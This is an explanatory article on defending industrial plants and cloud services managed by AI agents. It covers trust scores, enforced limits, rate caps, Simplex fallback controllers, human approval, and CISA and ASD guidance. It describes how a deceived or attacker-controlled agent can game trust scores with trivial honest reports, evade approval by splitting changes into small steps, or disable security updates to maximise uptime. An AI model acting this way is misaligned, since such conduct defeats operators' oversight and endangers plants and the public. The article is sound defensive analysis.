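Shared administration has already helped intruders. CISA and its partners describe how groups such as Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, steal credentials from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. If the office and the plant share accounts, intruders can use those credentials to move from one to the other. The agencies therefore recommend completely separate directories for the two.

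### Earning a reputation and spending it

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend giving agents trust scores and lowering them after unusual behaviour. A common formula, for an agent with $g$ good reports and $b$ bad ones, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

A new agent starts at 0.5. After 98 good reports its score is 0.99. Suppose the ticket shop acts on any report from an agent that scores at least 0.9. The agent can then make ten false reports before its score falls below the limit, because

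$$\frac{98+1}{98+10+2} = \frac{99}{110} = 0.9$$

With 998 good reports, the attacker could make 110 false ones. It needs about nine honest reports for each false one, and the honest ones can be about trivial things. The formula also assumes that the shop detects every false report. If the shop detects only half and counts the rest as good, the attacker can make more than twice as many false reports.

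The shop could keep separate scores for important and trivial work, or cut a score to zero after one serious falsehood. The second option would also punish an honest agent for a single fault, and an attacker could discredit a good agent by tampering once with what it reads. The agencies do not discuss how attackers might exploit trust scores. It seems safer to remove permissions because of a low score than to grant dangerous ones because of a high score.

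### Limits that do not depend on belief

A limit works against a deceived manager only if another program enforces it. That program should sit between the manager and the system, use no language model, and be impossible for the manager to change.

| Limit | Example | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | The operator may restart a copy, add copies or restore the last approved settings | It restarts every copy at once |
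| Safe range | The shop always has between five and 40 copies | The number drops to five just as sales open |
| Rate of change | Cooling power changes by at most 2% a minute | A slow change continues for hours |
| Reversible steps | A new version runs on one copy first, and the old version stays available | The new version leaks customers' data before anyone restores the old one |

A list of allowed actions would have blocked the harmful remedies in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments if it had left out new software sources, old software versions and changes to security settings. The operator would still have believed the false diagnosis. Lists also help when there is no attacker. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that disables security updates because its goal is to maximise uptime and updates require restarts.

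Safe ranges have to cover combinations as well as single values. A pump may be safe at full speed and a valve may be safe when closed, but running the pump at full speed against the closed valve could burst a pipe.

Changes to settings are the easiest to reverse. CISA and its partners recommend making a full backup immediately before and after any change to a plant's configuration, and regularly testing that the backups work. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended being able to reverse an agent's actions and to halt it during a task. Neither measure can undo physical damage, so an owner needs stronger checks before an action that could cause it.

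### A cap of 2% a minute

Suppose an attacker has deceived the program that sets a small power station's output. A separate device prevents the program from changing the output by more than 2% a minute, and staff detect and stop the attack after ten minutes. The largest possible increase is

$$1.02^{10} - 1 \approx 0.219$$

or about 22%. This figure does not depend on what the attacker did or why the program believed it.

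The size of the increase depends on how quickly staff act. If they notice after ten minutes but take another five to stop the program, the increase can reach 35%. If nobody notices for an hour, output can more than triple, unless the station reaches its physical limit first. The owner should also limit the total change since a person last approved the setting.

The cap on how fast output can rise must also apply to the station as a whole. If five programs can each raise the output by 2% a minute, the increase can compound to 169% after ten minutes. The owner also needs a maximum output, because even if the whole station is limited to 2% a minute, an attacker can pass 15% above the starting output in the eighth minute, which may be enough to disconnect a power line.

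The cap slows justified changes just as much. Suppose another line fails and the station needs to cut its output by 30% within ten minutes. At 2% a minute, it can cut only 18%. The table shows the same conflict for increases.

| Cap per minute | Largest increase in ten minutes | Time to make a justified 50% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 41 minutes |
| 2% | 22% | 21 minutes |
| 5% | 63% | 9 minutes |
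| 10% | 159% | 5 minutes |

The owner could let output fall faster than it rises, if a fall is usually safer, but an attacker who wanted to cause a blackout would then force output down. An emergency override has a similar weakness, because an attacker may be able to make conditions look like an emergency. The override would be safer if it required confirmation from an instrument that the program does not use, or from two people.

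### A simple controller that takes over

An owner can benefit from a complex controller without relying on it for safety by pairing it with a simple one. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, called Simplex, in 2001. The complex controller normally runs the plant. A small decision program monitors the plant and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the plant. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the decision program. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the established control rules of the 747.

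Suppose a learned controller fills a cooling-water tank that overflows at 200 centimetres. With the inlet fully open, the water rises 5 centimetres a minute. The simple controller only closes the inlet, which takes four minutes. The decision program reads the gauge once a minute, and the gauge can be wrong by 3 centimetres. If the water keeps rising at full speed until the inlet is completely closed, the simple controller has to take over at a reading of

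$$200 - (4 \times 5) - (1 \times 5) - 3 = 172 \text{ centimetres}$$

With this rule, even an attacker with complete control of the learned controller cannot make the tank overflow. The drawback is that the learned controller cannot normally use 28 centimetres of the tank. A faster inlet valve would recover some of that space.

The guarantee depends on the gauge being accurate. If an attacker makes it read 10 centimetres too low, the water is at 182 centimetres when the gauge reads 172, and it can still rise another 25. The tank can then overflow by 7 centimetres, even though the decision program and the simple controller have both worked correctly. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve would prevent this, because the false reading would not affect it. The decision program and the simple controller must also be out of the attacker's reach, which is hard to ensure, since attackers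 can target safety equipment too, as Triton did when it attacked a plant's safety controllers.

An attacker can also trigger the takeover by pushing the plant close to the limit. The takeover should be safe, but it leaves the owner with the less efficient controller.

Simplex suits cloud services less well because a safe condition is harder to define for them. The ticket shop could replace a misbehaving operator with the fixed scaling rule and the last approved settings, and check that at least five copies are running with encryption on. But the shop has no equivalent of the tank calculation that would cover every setting an intruder might exploit, and the fixed scaling rule would still respond to false demand.

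### What official guidance asks for

The December 2025 principles for AI in OT, from CISA and its partners, recommend something close to Simplex. Owners should set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, for example when an AI system's output falls below its safety requirements. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the system. The agencies advise sending data out of the plant for AI to analyse, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

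| Guidance | Main requests | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, AI in OT (December 2025) | Human involvement in critical decisions, safe limits, a return to non-AI control | Which safety standards an AI system should meet, and whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for OT |
| CISA and partners, zero trust for OT (April 2026) | Separate accounts for office and plant, signed messages, emergency access | How to apply these controls to a manager built on AI |
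| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, agentic AI (released at the end of April 2026) | Low-risk tasks only, one identity per agent, approval according to the stakes | How to test agents reliably, and how to make sure that approving agents are independent |

The agentic AI guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This fits awkwardly with its recommendation that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The second recommendation may be meant for organisations that use agents for riskier tasks anyway.

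The US National Security Agency published its own guidance on zero trust for OT in October 2026. The guidance is mainly for military and national security systems, and the agency's announcement set no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. The agency warned that AI gives attackers new ways into OT and speeds up their work, ExecutiveGov reports.

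Following such advice takes a lot of work. The Pentagon's November 2025 zero-trust guidance for OT lists 84 minimum activities and 21 advanced ones, according to Federal News Network's *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust* (2026). The December 2025 principles are voluntary, and they state that existing international AI standards mostly concern office systems.

### Human approval

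Both the OT principles and the agentic AI guidance rely on people to approve dangerous actions, but neither reports how often reviewers catch a harmful one. An approver who sees only an agent's report may have no better evidence than the agent did, and too many requests lead to careless approval. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they see and hear themselves.

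An agent could also avoid review by dividing a change into small steps. If the power station requires approval for any change above 10%, five increases of 2.5% raise output by 13% without anyone's approval. The limit should apply to the total change since the last approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

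Some decisions also have to be made faster than a person can make them. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can get worse before operators know about it. But an automatic response to an intrusion can also do damage. Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate, another speaker at the event that MeriTalk covered, objected to automatic repair in OT because it could interrupt a base's supply of clean water. An owner can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance which responses can safely be automatic, such as closing the tank's inlet, and which need a person.

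### Manual operation

If no automated controller is trustworthy, staff may have to run the plant by hand. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to do this. Manual operation also requires accurate information, because staff who read a falsified screen will make the same mistakes as a deceived program.

The number of trained staff limits how long they can continue. Suppose a water company has 30 pumping stations, each needing one person at all times. In 12-hour shifts, that takes 60 people a day. A company with 60 trained people could manage for a day or two if nobody was ill or on leave. To continue indefinitely with a 48-hour working week, it would need 105.

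The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the coalition published in November 2026, argues that the ability to keep operating through disruption should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

An owner can find out how long manual operation would last by trying it. Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT, who spoke at the same event as Dimachkie, recommended hour-long discussion exercises as a cheap first step. These can reveal that nobody knows who may disconnect a controller, but only a practical drill can test whether 60 people can run 30 pumping stations overnight. A drill carries some risk because staff would be practising on a working water supply.
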